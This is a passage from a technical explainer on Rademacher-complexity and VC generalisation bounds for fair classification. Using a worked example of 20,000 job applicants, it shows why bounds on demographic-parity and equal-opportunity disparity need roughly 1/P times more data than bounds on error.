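# When fairness constraints need more samples than accuracy: Rademacher-complexity bounds on discrimination and error

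## What do error, disparity and a generalisation bound measure?

A classifier is a rule that uses recorded facts about people to assign each person to one of two classes, such as applicants to interview and applicants to turn down. Machine learning produces such rules by searching a large set of them for one that does well on past cases. Fair classification, a branch of machine learning, also requires some rate, such as the share of people selected, to be the same for different groups. The usual settings are credit, employment, education and criminal justice, because anti-discrimination law applies there and learned rules increasingly influence the decisions.

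The accuracy and fairness requirements both concern people who are not in the training data. A rule can make few mistakes on the training data but many on new people from the same population, and it can select two groups at equal rates in the data but at unequal rates among new people. For both problems, statistical learning theory provides generalisation bounds, which limit the difference between a figure measured on a sample and the same figure in the population. These bounds are useful only when the sample is large enough. The required size depends on which people the figure averages over and whether anyone used the sample to choose the rule.

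### The data

Each example is a triple (X, G, Y), where X is the features the classifier may use, G is the person's group, and Y is the label, the true outcome that the classifier tries to predict, coded 1 or 0. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, write this triple as (X, A, Y) and point out that X may include the group itself or a feature that correlates with it, such as a postcode. Deleting the group from the features therefore does little good, since other features often encode it.

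A classifier h turns X into a prediction h(X), again 1 or 0. The learning algorithm chooses h from a hypothesis class H, such as all linear threshold rules on a given list of features. The sample is n independent draws from one fixed population. If next year's applicants come from a different population, none of the guarantees below apply to them.

For example, an employer might have records of 20,000 job applicants in two groups. An applicant's label is 1 if they are qualified, and a prediction of 1 means the employer selects them.

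| | Qualified | Not qualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3,600 (18%) | 14,400 (72%) | 18,000 (90%) |
| Group B | 400 (2%) | 1,600 (8%) | 2,000 (10%) |

The percentages are shares of all 20,000, and for simplicity the population has the same percentages. A cell is a set of people over whom a rate is computed, and the cell share, P, is the cell's proportion of the population. The qualified members of group B form a cell with P = 0.02.

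### Error and the three fairness measures

The error of a classifier is the probability of a wrong prediction:

err(h) = Pr(h(X) ≠ Y).

Its sample version is the number of wrong predictions divided by n. Every applicant counts equally, whatever their group or label.

The fairness measures compare rates between groups. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, Pr(h(X) = 1 | G = A) = Pr(h(X) = 1 | G = B). On the sample, the selection rate of group B is the number of its members selected divided by its size, 2,000. The disparity is the absolute difference between the two groups' selection rates.

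Demographic parity ignores the label. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two objections from earlier work that stem from this. The first is that demographic parity allows careless selection in one of the groups. Suppose the employer selects the 3,600 qualified members of group A and 400 unqualified members of group B. Both groups then have a selection rate of 20%, so the disparity is zero, although no qualified member of group B gets an interview. Hardt and colleagues add that this can happen unintentionally when there is little training data for one group. The second objection is that demographic parity rules out even a perfect classifier whenever the groups differ in their share of positive labels. This objection does not apply to these applicants, since 20% of each group are qualified.

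Hardt and colleagues proposed two measures that use the label. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, meaning that Pr(h(X) = 1 | G = g, Y = 1) is the same for every group g. Qualified people then have the same chance of selection in every group. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which condition on Y = 0 instead. A perfect classifier always satisfies both. In a sample, each rate is the number of selected people in a cell divided by the number of people in that cell. The true positive rate of group B, for instance, has a denominator of 400. Equalized odds involves two differences, one for each label, and *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) takes the larger as the disparity.

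Papers define disparity slightly differently. Agarwal and colleagues compare each group's rate with the overall rate, while Hardt and colleagues compare the groups with each other. Here, a tenth of the applicants are in group B, so the gap between B's selection rate and the overall rate is nine tenths of the gap between B's rate and A's, and the choice of definition matters little.

The denominator matters far more. Changing the decision on one qualified member of group B moves the sample error by 1/20,000 and that group's true positive rate by 1/400. Error is the average of the mistake rates in the table's four inner cells, weighted by each cell's share. Qualified members of group B have a share of 2%, so a classifier that rejects all 400 of them and gets everyone else right has an error of only 2%. Its true positive rate is 1 in group A and 0 in group B, so its equal-opportunity disparity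 is 1, the largest value possible.

Woodworth and colleagues favour comparing conditional rates, partly because this gives whoever builds the classifier a reason to collect enough data on minorities. Comparing joint probabilities, such as the probability that an applicant belongs to B, is qualified and gets selected, would avoid small denominators, but they reject this approach. That probability can never exceed 0.02 here, so a tolerance of 0.02 would allow a classifier to exclude every qualified person in group B.

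Exact equality on a sample is usually impossible. In an example from Woodworth and colleagues, one cell has two people and another has three, so the rates can only be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second. Only trivial or perfect classifiers can make them equal. Even when the sample rates agree, the population rates almost certainly differ. Work on finite samples therefore allows a tolerance and tries to bound the true disparity. Hardt and colleagues had set this problem aside by assuming that the population frequencies were known, because a sample gives them very accurately when groups and labels are "reasonably well balanced", which is not the case when a cell has only 2% of the applicants.

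### The gap for one fixed classifier

The difference between a quantity on the sample and the same quantity in the population is the generalisation gap. The simplest case is the error of a classifier that somebody fixed before seeing the sample. Each applicant then contributes a 1 (mistake) or a 0 (no mistake), the contributions are independent, and the sample error is their average. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from its expectation:

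Pr(gap > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the form that people use. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

For the 20,000 applicants and δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is 3.69 and the bound is 0.0096. An old screening rule that gets 15% of these applicants wrong has a population error between about 14% and 16%, with 95% confidence. The bound does not depend on how complicated the rule is, so a neural network with a billion parameters gets the same 0.0096 as a one-line rule, provided that it was finished before the sample was collected.

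### Why a chosen classifier needs uniform convergence

Hoeffding's inequality applies only to functions chosen without using the data, so it does not cover any classifier trained on the sample.

For example, suppose we set the predictions of a million classifiers by tossing a separate fair coin for each classifier and each possible applicant, then test them all on the same 20 people. Each classifier has a population error of 1/2. For any one chosen before the test, Hoeffding's inequality puts the gap between sample and population error below 0.31 with 95% confidence. But a given classifier gets all 20 people right with probability 1/2²⁰, roughly one in a million, so the chance that at least one of the million does so is about 61%. In that case, an algorithm that picks the best performer will return a classifier with a sample error of 0 and a gap of 1/2. *Introduction to Statistical Learning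 Theory*, by Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, gives the extreme case, the class of all functions. That class always contains a function that matches every label in the sample and is wrong everywhere else, so its sample error is 0 and its population error is 1.

Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each fixed classifier, so only a few samples give a misleading error, but those samples differ between classifiers. With enough classifiers, nearly every sample is misleading for at least one of them, and a training algorithm tends to find that one.

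The standard remedy is to bound the gap for every classifier in H at once. Such a guarantee goes by the name of uniform convergence. It covers whatever the algorithm returns, since the algorithm has to return a member of H. When H has N members, one can simply add up their failure probabilities, which replaces 2 exp(−2nε²) by 2N exp(−2nε²) and gives a gap of at most

√( (ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ).

The price is only logarithmic. For a million classifiers and 20,000 applicants the bound is 0.021, a little over twice the figure for one.

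Uniform convergence also covers randomized classifiers, which pick a member of H at random for each prediction. Agarwal and colleagues use randomized classifiers because these can achieve better combinations of error and disparity than single members of H. A randomized classifier's error is an average of its members' errors, so if every member has a gap below some number, the randomized classifier does too.

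The bound can be much larger than the true gap of the trained classifier, because it has to hold for the worst classifier in H, which may be one that no sensible algorithm would return.

### Rademacher complexity

Most classes used in practice are infinite, so a bound that counts classifiers doesn't work for them. Linear rules, for example, have continuous weights, so ln N is infinite. But many of these rules make the same predictions on the n people in the sample, so a bound can instead depend on how flexibly the class can label those people. Rademacher complexity measures this flexibility by how well the class can fit random labels.

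Attach to each person i in the sample a random sign σ_i, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then find the classifier in H whose selections agree best with the signs, and average over the signs and over samples:

R_n(H) = E [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σ_i h(x_i) ].

(For infinite classes, the maximum is strictly speaking a supremum.) A classifier scores well when it selects the people with a plus and leaves out those with a minus. Since the signs contain no information about the people, a high score shows only that the class is flexible.

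R_n(H) lies between 0 and 1/2. It is 0 if H contains a single classifier, because the positive and negative signs cancel on average. It is 1/2 if H can fit any labels and no two people have identical features. Some classifier then selects exactly the people with a plus, and its score is the fraction of pluses, which averages 1/2. A class with two members, "select everyone" and "select no one", shows the typical behaviour between these extremes. The higher of their two scores is the surplus of pluses over minuses divided by n, or zero if there is no surplus, and it averages about 0.4/√n.

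The standard bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every h in H simultaneously:

gap ≤ 2R_n(H) + √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* proves the one-sided version, which bounds how far the population error exceeds the sample error. The proof starts from the largest gap over the class, which is random because it depends on the sample. Replacing one person in the sample changes this gap by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which generalises Hoeffding's to functions with this property, then shows that the gap is at most √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ) above its expected value with probability at least 1 − δ.

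The expected value is harder to bound. The proof replaces the unknown population error with the error on an imaginary second sample of n people. Because both samples come from the same population, swapping the i-th person of one with the i-th person of the other changes no probabilities. Random swaps are therefore equivalent to putting random signs on the differences between the samples, and separating the two terms in each difference gives a bound of twice the Rademacher complexity of the mistakes. The mistake indicator equals the prediction for people with label 0 and one minus the prediction for people with label 1. Flipping a random sign doesn't change its distribution, so the mistakes and the predictions have the same complexity. Running the argument once in each direction, with failure probability δ/2 each time, turns ln(1/δ) into ln(2/δ).

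The bound behaves as expected in both extreme cases. For a single classifier, the first term is zero and the bound reduces to Hoeffding's. When the class can fit any labels, the first term is 1, so the bound is uninformative because the gap can never exceed 1.

Constants differ between texts, which matters when combining their results. Where classifiers output −1 and +1, the complexity is twice as large and the bound has R_n(H) in place of 2R_n(H), as the textbook chapter shows. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, include the factor 2 in the definition and take the absolute value of the sum. Agarwal and colleagues also take the absolute value, but they use the worst set of n points instead of averaging over samples as the definition above does. With an absolute value, even a single classifier can have a complexity of up to 1/√n, because chance imbalances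 in the signs no longer cancel. The bound used by Agarwal and colleagues has an extra 2/√n, which is 0.014 for 20,000 people.

### How fast the complexity shrinks

For most common classes, R_n(H) is at most C/√n, where the constant C depends on the class. Agarwal and colleagues list linear functions with bounded weights, neural networks and every class with finite VC dimension as examples.

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three points that are not in a row into any two groups, but with four points at least one labelling is always impossible, so their VC dimension is 3. Linear rules on d features have VC dimension d + 1. The VC dimension is often close to the number of adjustable parameters, but not always. The curves sin(ωt) have only one parameter, ω,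 but their VC dimension is infinite because a fast enough oscillation can match any pattern of labels.

The link to Rademacher complexity runs through the number of different labellings that H can produce on n points. While n is no larger than the VC dimension v, this number can be 2ⁿ. Beyond that it grows only like a power of n, and it is at most (en/v)^v, where e is 2.718. In effect the infinite class shrinks to a finite one, the logarithm of whose size takes the place of ln N. For outputs of 0 and 1 the result is

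R_n(H) ≤ √( v ln(en/v) / 2n ).

Bousquet and colleagues sketch a finer argument that removes the logarithm and leaves a constant times √(v/n). VC dimension does not depend on the population, so bounds based on it must hold for the worst one. Rademacher complexity depends on where the data lie, and Bartlett and Mendelson show that error bounds based on it are never much worse than the VC bounds and can be considerably better.

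### The error bound for the applicants

Suppose that the employer's hypothesis class has R_n(H) = 5/√n, which is 0.035 for 20,000 applicants. This is a modest class. A linear rule on four features has VC dimension 5, and the formula above gives it a complexity of at most 0.034. With δ = 0.05 the bound on the gap in error is

2 × 0.0354 + 0.0096 ≈ 0.080.

Nearly nine tenths of this comes from the freedom to choose a classifier. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% adds only 0.004, whereas doubling the class's complexity adds 0.071. Both terms shrink like 1/√n, so halving the gap to 0.040 takes four times as many applicants, or 80,000. The sample complexity is the number of examples needed to reach a stated tolerance with a stated probability.

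If the trained classifier gets 12% of the sample wrong, its population error lies between about 4% and 20%. The upper end is no better than an employer rejecting every applicant, which would also be wrong about 20% of the time. The 0.080 margin applies to error, which is an average over all 20,000, and the corresponding bounds on disparity are wider.

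## Why is a disparity bound wider than an error bound for the same data?

A disparity is the difference between two rates, each computed on only part of the sample. To bound it, we apply the theorem that gives the 0.080 bound on error once to each of these smaller samples.

### The derivation

For equal opportunity, let t_A and t_B be a classifier's true positive rates in the population, and let s_A and s_B be the same rates in the sample. The true disparity is |t_A − t_B| and the sample disparity is |s_A − s_B|. By the triangle inequality,

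gap in disparity ≤ |t_A − s_A| + |t_B − s_B|.

We therefore only need to bound the gap between each group's sample rate and its true rate. These two gaps add up in full when the sample overstates one group's rate and understates the other's.

Each rate has a random denominator. This sample contains 400 qualified members of group B, but another draw of 20,000 applicants might contain 380 or 425. The way round this is to condition on the count. Once we know that m people in the sample belong to the cell, those m people are independent draws from the cell's own population, and the rate is an ordinary average over them. The standard bound then applies with m in place of n. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

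|t_B − s_B| ≤ 2R_m(H) + √( ln(2/δ) / 2m ).

This is true for each possible value of m, so it is also true for the value that the sample happens to have.

The argument works only if membership of the cell does not depend on the classifier. Cells defined by group and label meet this condition. Predictive parity does not meet it, because it requires that the people selected from each group be qualified at the same rate, and who counts as a "selected member of group B" depends on which classifier in H is used. Agarwal and colleagues exclude predictive parity from their framework for this reason.

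Both groups' bounds have to hold at once, so each gets half of the permitted failure probability. With m_A and m_B for the two counts, the result is

gap in disparity ≤ 2R_{m_A}(H) + 2R_{m_B}(H) + √( ln(4/δ) / 2m_A ) + √( ln(4/δ) / 2m_B ).

For demographic parity, the counts are the sizes of the whole groups. Equalized odds involves four cells, each with a failure probability of δ/4, and the gap is at most the larger of the two sums. Like the error bound, these bounds cover randomized classifiers.

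Both bounds include the complexity of the class, which appears in the error bound as 2R_n(H), but the error bound uses its value for the whole sample and the disparity bound uses its value for smaller cells. The employer's class has a complexity of 5/√n, which is 0.035 for the whole sample and 0.25 for a cell of 400 people. For a cell of 100, it would be 0.5, the maximum. A class can therefore have low complexity on the whole sample and still be very flexible on the qualified members of group B.

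(Strictly, the average in R_m(H) runs over samples from the cell, so its constant could differ between cells. The worst-case definition that Agarwal and colleagues use avoids this. The figures below assume 5/√m in every cell.)

### The bounds for the applicants

The table below gives each rate's margin with δ = 0.05 split between the groups. The error row, included for comparison, needs no split.

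| Quantity | People | Complexity term | Confidence term | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 20,000 | 0.071 | 0.010 | 0.080 |
| Selection rate, group A | 18,000 | 0.075 | 0.011 | 0.086 |
| Selection rate, group B | 2,000 | 0.224 | 0.033 | 0.257 |
| True positive rate, group A | 3,600 | 0.167 | 0.025 | 0.191 |
| True positive rate, group B | 400 | 0.500 | 0.074 | 0.574 |

Adding the margins for the two selection rates gives 0.34 for demographic parity, and adding those for the two true positive rates gives 0.765 for equal opportunity. The margin for equalized odds is only slightly wider, since splitting δ four ways raises 0.765 to 0.773, and the cells of unqualified people are larger and have smaller margins.

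If the employer trains a classifier whose true positive rates are identical for the two groups in the sample, the bound still allows those rates to differ by up to 0.77 in the population. Since no disparity can exceed 1, this rules out very little. The same data determine the classifier's error to within 0.08.

### Where the extra width comes from

The small cell is the main cause, but a disparity bound is also wider because it needs two estimates, each with an upper and a lower bound. An employer concerned about error only has to know that it isn't much higher than it is in the sample. A disparity can be worse than it looks because the sample understates the higher rate or overstates the lower one, and nobody knows beforehand which group has the higher rate in the population. The disparity bound therefore requires four one-sided bounds instead of one.

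For equal opportunity, the causes contribute as follows when we add them one at a time.

| Bound | Margin |
|---|---|
| Upper bound on error, 20,000 people | 0.079 |
| The same bound on a rate in a cell of 400 | 0.561 |
| Plus the same bound on a rate in a cell of 3,600 | 0.748 |
| Upper and lower bounds on both rates, with δ/4 for each | 0.765 |

Covering both directions widens the bound little because δ appears only inside a logarithm. The second estimate has a larger effect, which is greatest when the groups are equal in size. Balanced data narrow the difference between the two bounds, but with 10,000 applicants in each group, the margin for demographic parity would still be 0.23, almost three times the margin for error.

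### The 1/P factor

A cell with share P contains about nP of the n people in the sample. When the complexity shrinks like 1/√n, each margin in the first table is about 11.4 divided by the square root of the number of people it covers, which gives 11.4/√n for error and 11.4/√(nP) for the cell. Making the cell's margin as small as the error margin therefore takes a sample about 1/P times as large, or 10 times for group B's selection rate and 50 times for its true positive rate.

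The other group's cell further increases the number of samples needed. If P is the smaller share and P′ the larger, the multiplier is (1 + √(P/P′))², which is close to 1 when the larger cell is much bigger than the smaller one and reaches 4 when the two are equal. Here it is 16/9 for both fairness measures. After a small correction for splitting δ, a margin of 0.080 requires about 363,000 applicants for demographic parity and 1.8 million for equal opportunity, compared with 20,000 for error.

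These figures assume that the employer wants the same tolerance for disparity as for error. An employer who accepts a tolerance of 0.34 for demographic-parity disparity needs no more than the original 20,000 samples. The figures are also upper bounds, so they show how much data is enough, but a lower bound would be needed to show that less would fail.

For the old screening rule, the complexity terms vanish, but the margin on its equal-opportunity disparity is still 0.099, about ten times the 0.0096 margin on its error. The factor therefore does not come from the richness of the class. Woodworth and colleagues prove a version for a single classifier under equalized odds, in which the gap is at most 2√( ln(16/δ) / nP ) for the smallest cell, or 0.24 for the applicants. The constants are looser, but the dependence on P is the same, and Agarwal and colleagues adapted the proof to whole classes.

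Replacing the count m by nP needs care because an unlucky sample can contain too few members of the cell. The chance that a cell has less than half its expected number is at most exp(−nP/8). Agarwal and colleagues require nP to be at least 8 ln(2/δ), which keeps this chance to at most δ/2, and then state the bound for nP/2 people. For the qualified members of group B, this condition requires about 1,500 applicants in total. Planning for half the expected count widens the margin by a factor of √2. An employer who already has the data can avoid this by using the actual count.

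Some published bounds depend more steeply on P, the smaller group's share. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives a sufficient sample size for demographic parity that grows like 1/P², up to logarithms. *Fair Active Learning in Low-Data Regimes* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound on equalized odds with the same dependence on P. That bound has no complexity term, so it covers only a classifier fixed in advance, yet its leading term for the applicants is 7.7. Conditioning on the counts gives 0.11 for the same quantity.

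The 2026 paper attributes its factor to inverse-probability weights. These weights express a group's selection rate as an average over the whole sample, giving each group member weight 1/P and everyone else weight 0. The terms then range from 0 to 1/P, and an inequality that uses only this range, such as Hoeffding's, widens the margin by a factor of 1/P and so multiplies the sample size by 1/P². But most of the terms are zero, so their variance is only about 1/P. Conditioning on the group's count takes advantage of this smaller variance and avoids the second factor of 1/P, at least for the uniform bound derived above.

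### From a bound to a guarantee for training

A disparity bound limits how far a classifier's disparity on the sample can be from its true disparity. It doesn't cover what happens when an algorithm searches for the most accurate classifier that looks fair on the sample, but Agarwal and colleagues prove a guarantee for that procedure.

They write fairness requirements as linear inequalities between conditional moments. A conditional moment μ_j is the average, over cell j, of some quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the person and the prediction. Demographic parity with two groups uses three moments: the selection rate of group A, that of group B and that of everyone. It takes four inequalities:

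μ_A − μ_all ≤ c, μ_all − μ_A ≤ c, and the same pair for group B.

The constraints have the form Mμ(h) ≤ c, where the matrix M holds the coefficients. Exact parity is the case c = 0. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and several other measures also fit this form.

On the sample, the algorithm has to use a looser limit, c + ε. Even a classifier with perfect parity in the population will usually show some disparity on a sample, so a strict limit would exclude it. The slack ε must be at least as large as the bound on the generalisation gap so that, with high probability, the most accurate fair classifier in the population, Q\*, passes the sample test. The algorithm's choice, Q̂, has a sample error no higher than that of Q\*, apart from any inaccuracy in the search. Applying the error bound to both classifiers shows that the population error of Q̂ exceeds that of Q\* by at most two error margins.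 Its population disparity can exceed c by up to 2ε, because the sample test permits one ε and the generalisation gap can add another.

If R_n(H) ≤ Cn^(−α), the theorem sets the slack for constraint k to

ε_k = C′ Σ_j |M_kj| n_j^(−α), with C′ ≥ 2C + 2 + √( ln(4/δ) / 2 ),

where n_j is the number of people in cell j and α is usually 1/2.

To find Q̂, the algorithm simulates a game with two players. One player picks classifiers to minimise the sample error plus penalties for breaking the constraints. The other adjusts the penalties, putting more weight on constraints that the chosen classifiers break, up to a total of B. The game stops when neither player could gain more than ν by changing its average choice, and Q̂ is a random mixture of the classifiers picked along the way. Theorem 2 applies to any such near-equilibrium:

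err(Q̂) ≤ err(Q\*) + 2ν + Õ(n^(−α)),

violation of constraint k ≤ c_k + (1 + 2ν)/B + Σ_j |M_kj| Õ(n_j^(−α)).

The symbol Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. More computation can make the terms with ν and B arbitrarily small, but the other terms shrink only with more data. Theorem 3 sets ν proportional to n^(−α) and B proportional to n^α, so the computational terms shrink at least as fast as the statistical ones. The number of rounds then grows like n^(4α), or n² in the usual case of α = 1/2.

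This leaves an excess error of order n^(−α) and an excess disparity of order n_j^(−α), where the smallest cell dominates. Since n_j is about nP, reducing the excess disparity to the size of the excess error takes 1/P times as many examples, whatever α is. The factor therefore also holds for classes whose complexity shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

In this theorem, a small group weakens only the fairness guarantee. The error guarantee still depends on the full n because the constraint has enough slack for Q\* to satisfy it. An employer who needs the population disparity to stay below a legal limit would instead make the sample constraint stricter than the limit, as Camilleri and colleagues recommend. The small group can then reduce accuracy too, because Q\* may not satisfy the stricter constraint. If the margin is wider than the limit, no stricter constraint can guarantee compliance.

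The theorem's prescribed slack can be very large. For the applicants, with C = 5 and 95% confidence overall, it is 0.40 for the selection rate of group B and 0.90 for its true positive rate. After doubling, the guarantee for demographic parity is about 0.8, and the one for equal opportunity is vacuous because it exceeds 1. Agarwal and colleagues tried slacks from 0.001 to 0.1 in their experiments, on data sets of between 7,918 and 60,420 people. The theorem establishes the rate at which disparity falls with more data but is a poor guide to setting the constraint.

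### Related Rademacher bounds

Two other papers also give an error bound that depends on the full sample size n and a disparity bound that depends on group sizes. *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints* (Donini, Oneto and colleagues, 2018) starts from any uniform bound B(n) on the gap, which may come from Rademacher complexity. It shows that the excess error is at most 2B(n) and the excess equal-opportunity disparity at most 2B(m_A) + 2B(m_B), where m_A and m_B count the people with positive labels in each group. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) extends the result to numerical scores, with an excess loss that depends on n and an excess disparity that depends on the size of the group. An earlier paper, *Neutralized Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalization Neutrality Bound* (Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2015), evaluates the complexity at the full n for both bounds.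 Its disparity measure compares how often the prediction agrees and disagrees with a person's predicted group, averaged over everybody. This avoids small denominators, but even reversing every decision about a group with a 10% share changes the measure by at most 0.2. *Fairness-Aware Learning with Restriction of Universal Dependency using f-Divergences* (Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2015) bounds a broader family of measures with no term for the complexity of the classifiers. However, the proof treats the classifier as fixed, so it does not justify the paper's later use of the bound for a classifier trained on the same sample.

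### Collecting data by group

So far the employer has drawn applicants at random, so the size of each cell depends on its share of the population. The employer could instead choose how many applicants to draw from each group. For a fixed total, the sum of the two groups' margins is smallest when the groups are equal in size. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a different bound. Its bound for demographic parity contains the term 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes, and this term is also smallest when the groups are equal.

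With the same budget of 20,000 applicants, the margins change as follows.

| | Random sample | 10,000 from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.080 | 0.115 |
| Demographic parity | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.77 | 0.51 |

The margin on error gets worse because group A makes up 90% of the population but only half of the new sample. To estimate the population error, the employer has to weight group A's error rate by 0.9 and group B's by 0.1. Group A's rate, which determines most of the estimate, is now measured on 10,000 people instead of 18,000. The selection rates and true positive rates don't need this weighting if the employer draws at random within each group.

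For demographic parity, a margin of 0.080 requires a balanced sample of about 82,000 people from each group, or 163,000 in total, compared with 363,000 in a random sample. The difference is larger when one group is rarer. If group B made up only 1% of the population, a random sample would need about 2.5 million people, while the balanced sample would still need 163,000. A balanced sample is harder to collect for equal opportunity, because the employer usually learns who is qualified only after assessing them. If a fifth of each group is qualified, the employer would have to assess about 817,000 people in total to find 82,000 qualified people in each group.

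Whether P appears in a sample complexity depends partly on which samples are counted. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) defines sample complexity as the minimum number needed from each group, so the group's share does not appear. The share still affects recruitment if members of the group are hard to find. At a 10% share, finding 82,000 members of group B means going through about 820,000 applicants.

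Collecting data by group helps most when group membership is easy to observe and labels are hard to obtain, as when the application form records the group but finding out whether someone is qualified takes a day of tests. Camilleri and colleagues study this situation with an algorithm that sees everyone's features and group and chooses whose labels to request. It requests some labels for equal numbers of people from each group, to measure disparity, and others for people on whom the candidate classifiers disagree, to improve accuracy. Choosing people by their features distorts both the rates within each group and the overall error, so the algorithm weights each person by the ratio of their share in the population to their chance of being selected for labelling. The weighted estimate of a rate is not exactly unbiased, because it is a ratio of two unbiased quantities.

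## Is the extra sample requirement real or a product of the proof?

The equal-opportunity bound requires 1.8 million applicants, but a tighter proof might reduce that number. Only a lower bound, which shows that smaller samples fail on some population, can rule this out. From here on, α stands for a disparity.

### The two-coin argument

Suppose an employer knows that a classifier selects exactly half of the qualified members of group A. In group B, it selects either half of the qualified members, for a disparity of 0, or a share of 1/2 + α, for a disparity of α. Telling these cases apart is like telling whether a coin is fair or lands heads with probability 1/2 + α, where each qualified member of group B in the sample is one toss. All other applicants look the same in both cases, so they don't help.

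With m tosses, the share of heads has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√m), which is 0.025 for 400 tosses. If α is 0.1, the two coins are four standard deviations apart, and a cut-off halfway between them gives the wrong answer about 2% of the time. If α is 0.02, they are only 0.8 standard deviations apart, and the same rule is wrong 34% of the time. A cut-off on the number of heads is the most powerful test by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, so no other rule does better on both coins. Reducing the errors to 5% for each coin takes about 2.7/α² tosses. For α = 0.02, that is 6,800 qualified members of group B, or about 340,000 applicants.

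Distinguishing a disparity of 0 from one of α therefore takes on the order of 1/(α²P) applicants. The same argument applies to error, except that every applicant counts as a coin toss, so distinguishing an error of 1/2 from 1/2 + α takes on the order of 1/α² applicants. So the extra factor of 1/P is real, even for a single fixed classifier.

Woodworth and colleagues test for equalized odds by checking whether the sample disparity exceeds α/2. They prove that this works with 16 ln(32/δ)/(α²P) examples, where P is the share of the smallest cell. This upper bound depends on α and P in the same way as the two-coin bound, but the constants are far apart. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it comes to 517,000 applicants, compared with 13,500 for the two coins. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* also describes its bound's dependence on group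 size as more than an artifact of the method. The two-coin argument supports only one of that bound's two factors of 1/P.

All this concerns measuring disparity. An algorithm that only has to produce a fair classifier could return "select no one", which has zero disparity and requires no data. A lower bound on the samples needed for training therefore has to require that the classifier also be accurate.

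### When the same sample chooses the classifier

Woodworth and colleagues study an algorithm that picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes among those whose equalized-odds disparity on the sample is below a limit. Their Lemma 3 gives upper bounds for the result. With v again the VC dimension of the class, the classifier's error exceeds that of the best perfectly fair classifier in the class by at most a constant times

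√( (v + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

and its disparity exceeds the sample limit by at most a constant times

√( (v + ln(1/δ)) / nP ).

The main text omits P from the second expression, but the appendix includes it in both the restated lemma and the proof. P belongs in the expression, because without it the bound would contradict the paper's Theorem 2 when P is small.

Theorem 2 is the lower bound. For some finite class H and some population, the classifier that this algorithm returns has, with probability at least 1/2, a true disparity of at least

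3 ln( (|H| − 1)/5 ) / 4nP.

The derivation in the appendix confirms that there is no square root here. The proof constructs a population in which the algorithm fails. The smallest cell of this population can be the qualified members of group B. The class contains one fair classifier, which is wrong about each person with probability α, whatever their group or label. It also contains many rivals that are right about everyone outside the small cell and wrong about each person in it with probability α, independently of one another. A rival has an error of only Pα, but its disparity is α.

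With α = 0.03, a million rivals and the usual 20,000 applicants, the fair classifier makes about 600 mistakes on the sample. A rival makes 12 on average, and the chance that it makes none is about six in a million. On average, then, about six rivals make no mistakes, and the chance of at least one is 99.8%. A classifier that makes no mistakes has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups, so it passes any fairness constraint on the sample, however strict. The algorithm therefore returns one of these rivals.

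The sample puts both its error and its disparity at zero. Its true error is 0.0006 and its true disparity is 0.03, which is 50 times as large, or exactly 1/P. The disparity that can go unnoticed also grows with the class, because among more rivals there will be luckier ones. Squaring the number of rivals roughly doubles it. (For a million rivals the theorem itself guarantees only 0.023, since the proof simplifies some of the probabilities.)

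For a finite class, ln|H| can replace v in the upper bound. To bring the disparity down to α, the upper bound gives a sample size of order ln|H|/(α²P), and the lower bound gives one of order ln|H|/(αP). The two depend in the same way on the group's share and the size of the class, but differ by a factor of 1/α. For the applicants and a million classifiers, conditioning on the counts gives an upper bound of about 0.20 on the gap in disparity, nine times the theorem's 0.023. Woodworth and colleagues say that Theorem 2 suggests Lemma 3 depends correctly on the problem's parameters. This is right for P and the class, but it doesn't explain the square root in the upper bound.

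The square root is missing because every rival in the example is almost always right. Suppose instead that each rival selects half of the qualified members of group A but only 40% of those in group B. In a cell of 400, a sample rate of 50% is about four standard deviations too high, so around 30 of a million rivals will reach it by luck and look fair on the sample. If the only truly fair classifier makes more mistakes on unqualified applicants than these rivals do, the algorithm returns one of them, with a true disparity of 0.1. In general, one of N rivals can look fair by luck in a cell of m people despite a true disparity of about √( ln N / 2m ). This has the same form as the upper bound, so in the worst case only the constants in Lemma 3 could be improved.

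Both examples require a large hypothesis class and a search that uses the same sample for accuracy and fairness. Woodworth and colleagues then remove the dependence on the class by correcting the classifier with held-out data.

### When labels are nearly noiseless

The two examples gave different rates because their variances differ. If a classifier selects people at a true rate r, the share it selects in a sample of m people has variance r(1 − r)/m. This variance is largest when r is 1/2 and close to zero when r is near 0 or 1. When some classifier in the class is nearly perfect, the low variance of its error rate allows tighter error bounds, and learning theorists call the result a fast rate.

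The simplest case is a class of N classifiers that contains a perfect one. The algorithm returns any classifier with no mistakes on the sample. A classifier whose true error exceeds ε gets through n examples without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). Adding up over the class, it is enough to have

n ≥ ( ln N + ln(1/δ) ) / ε.

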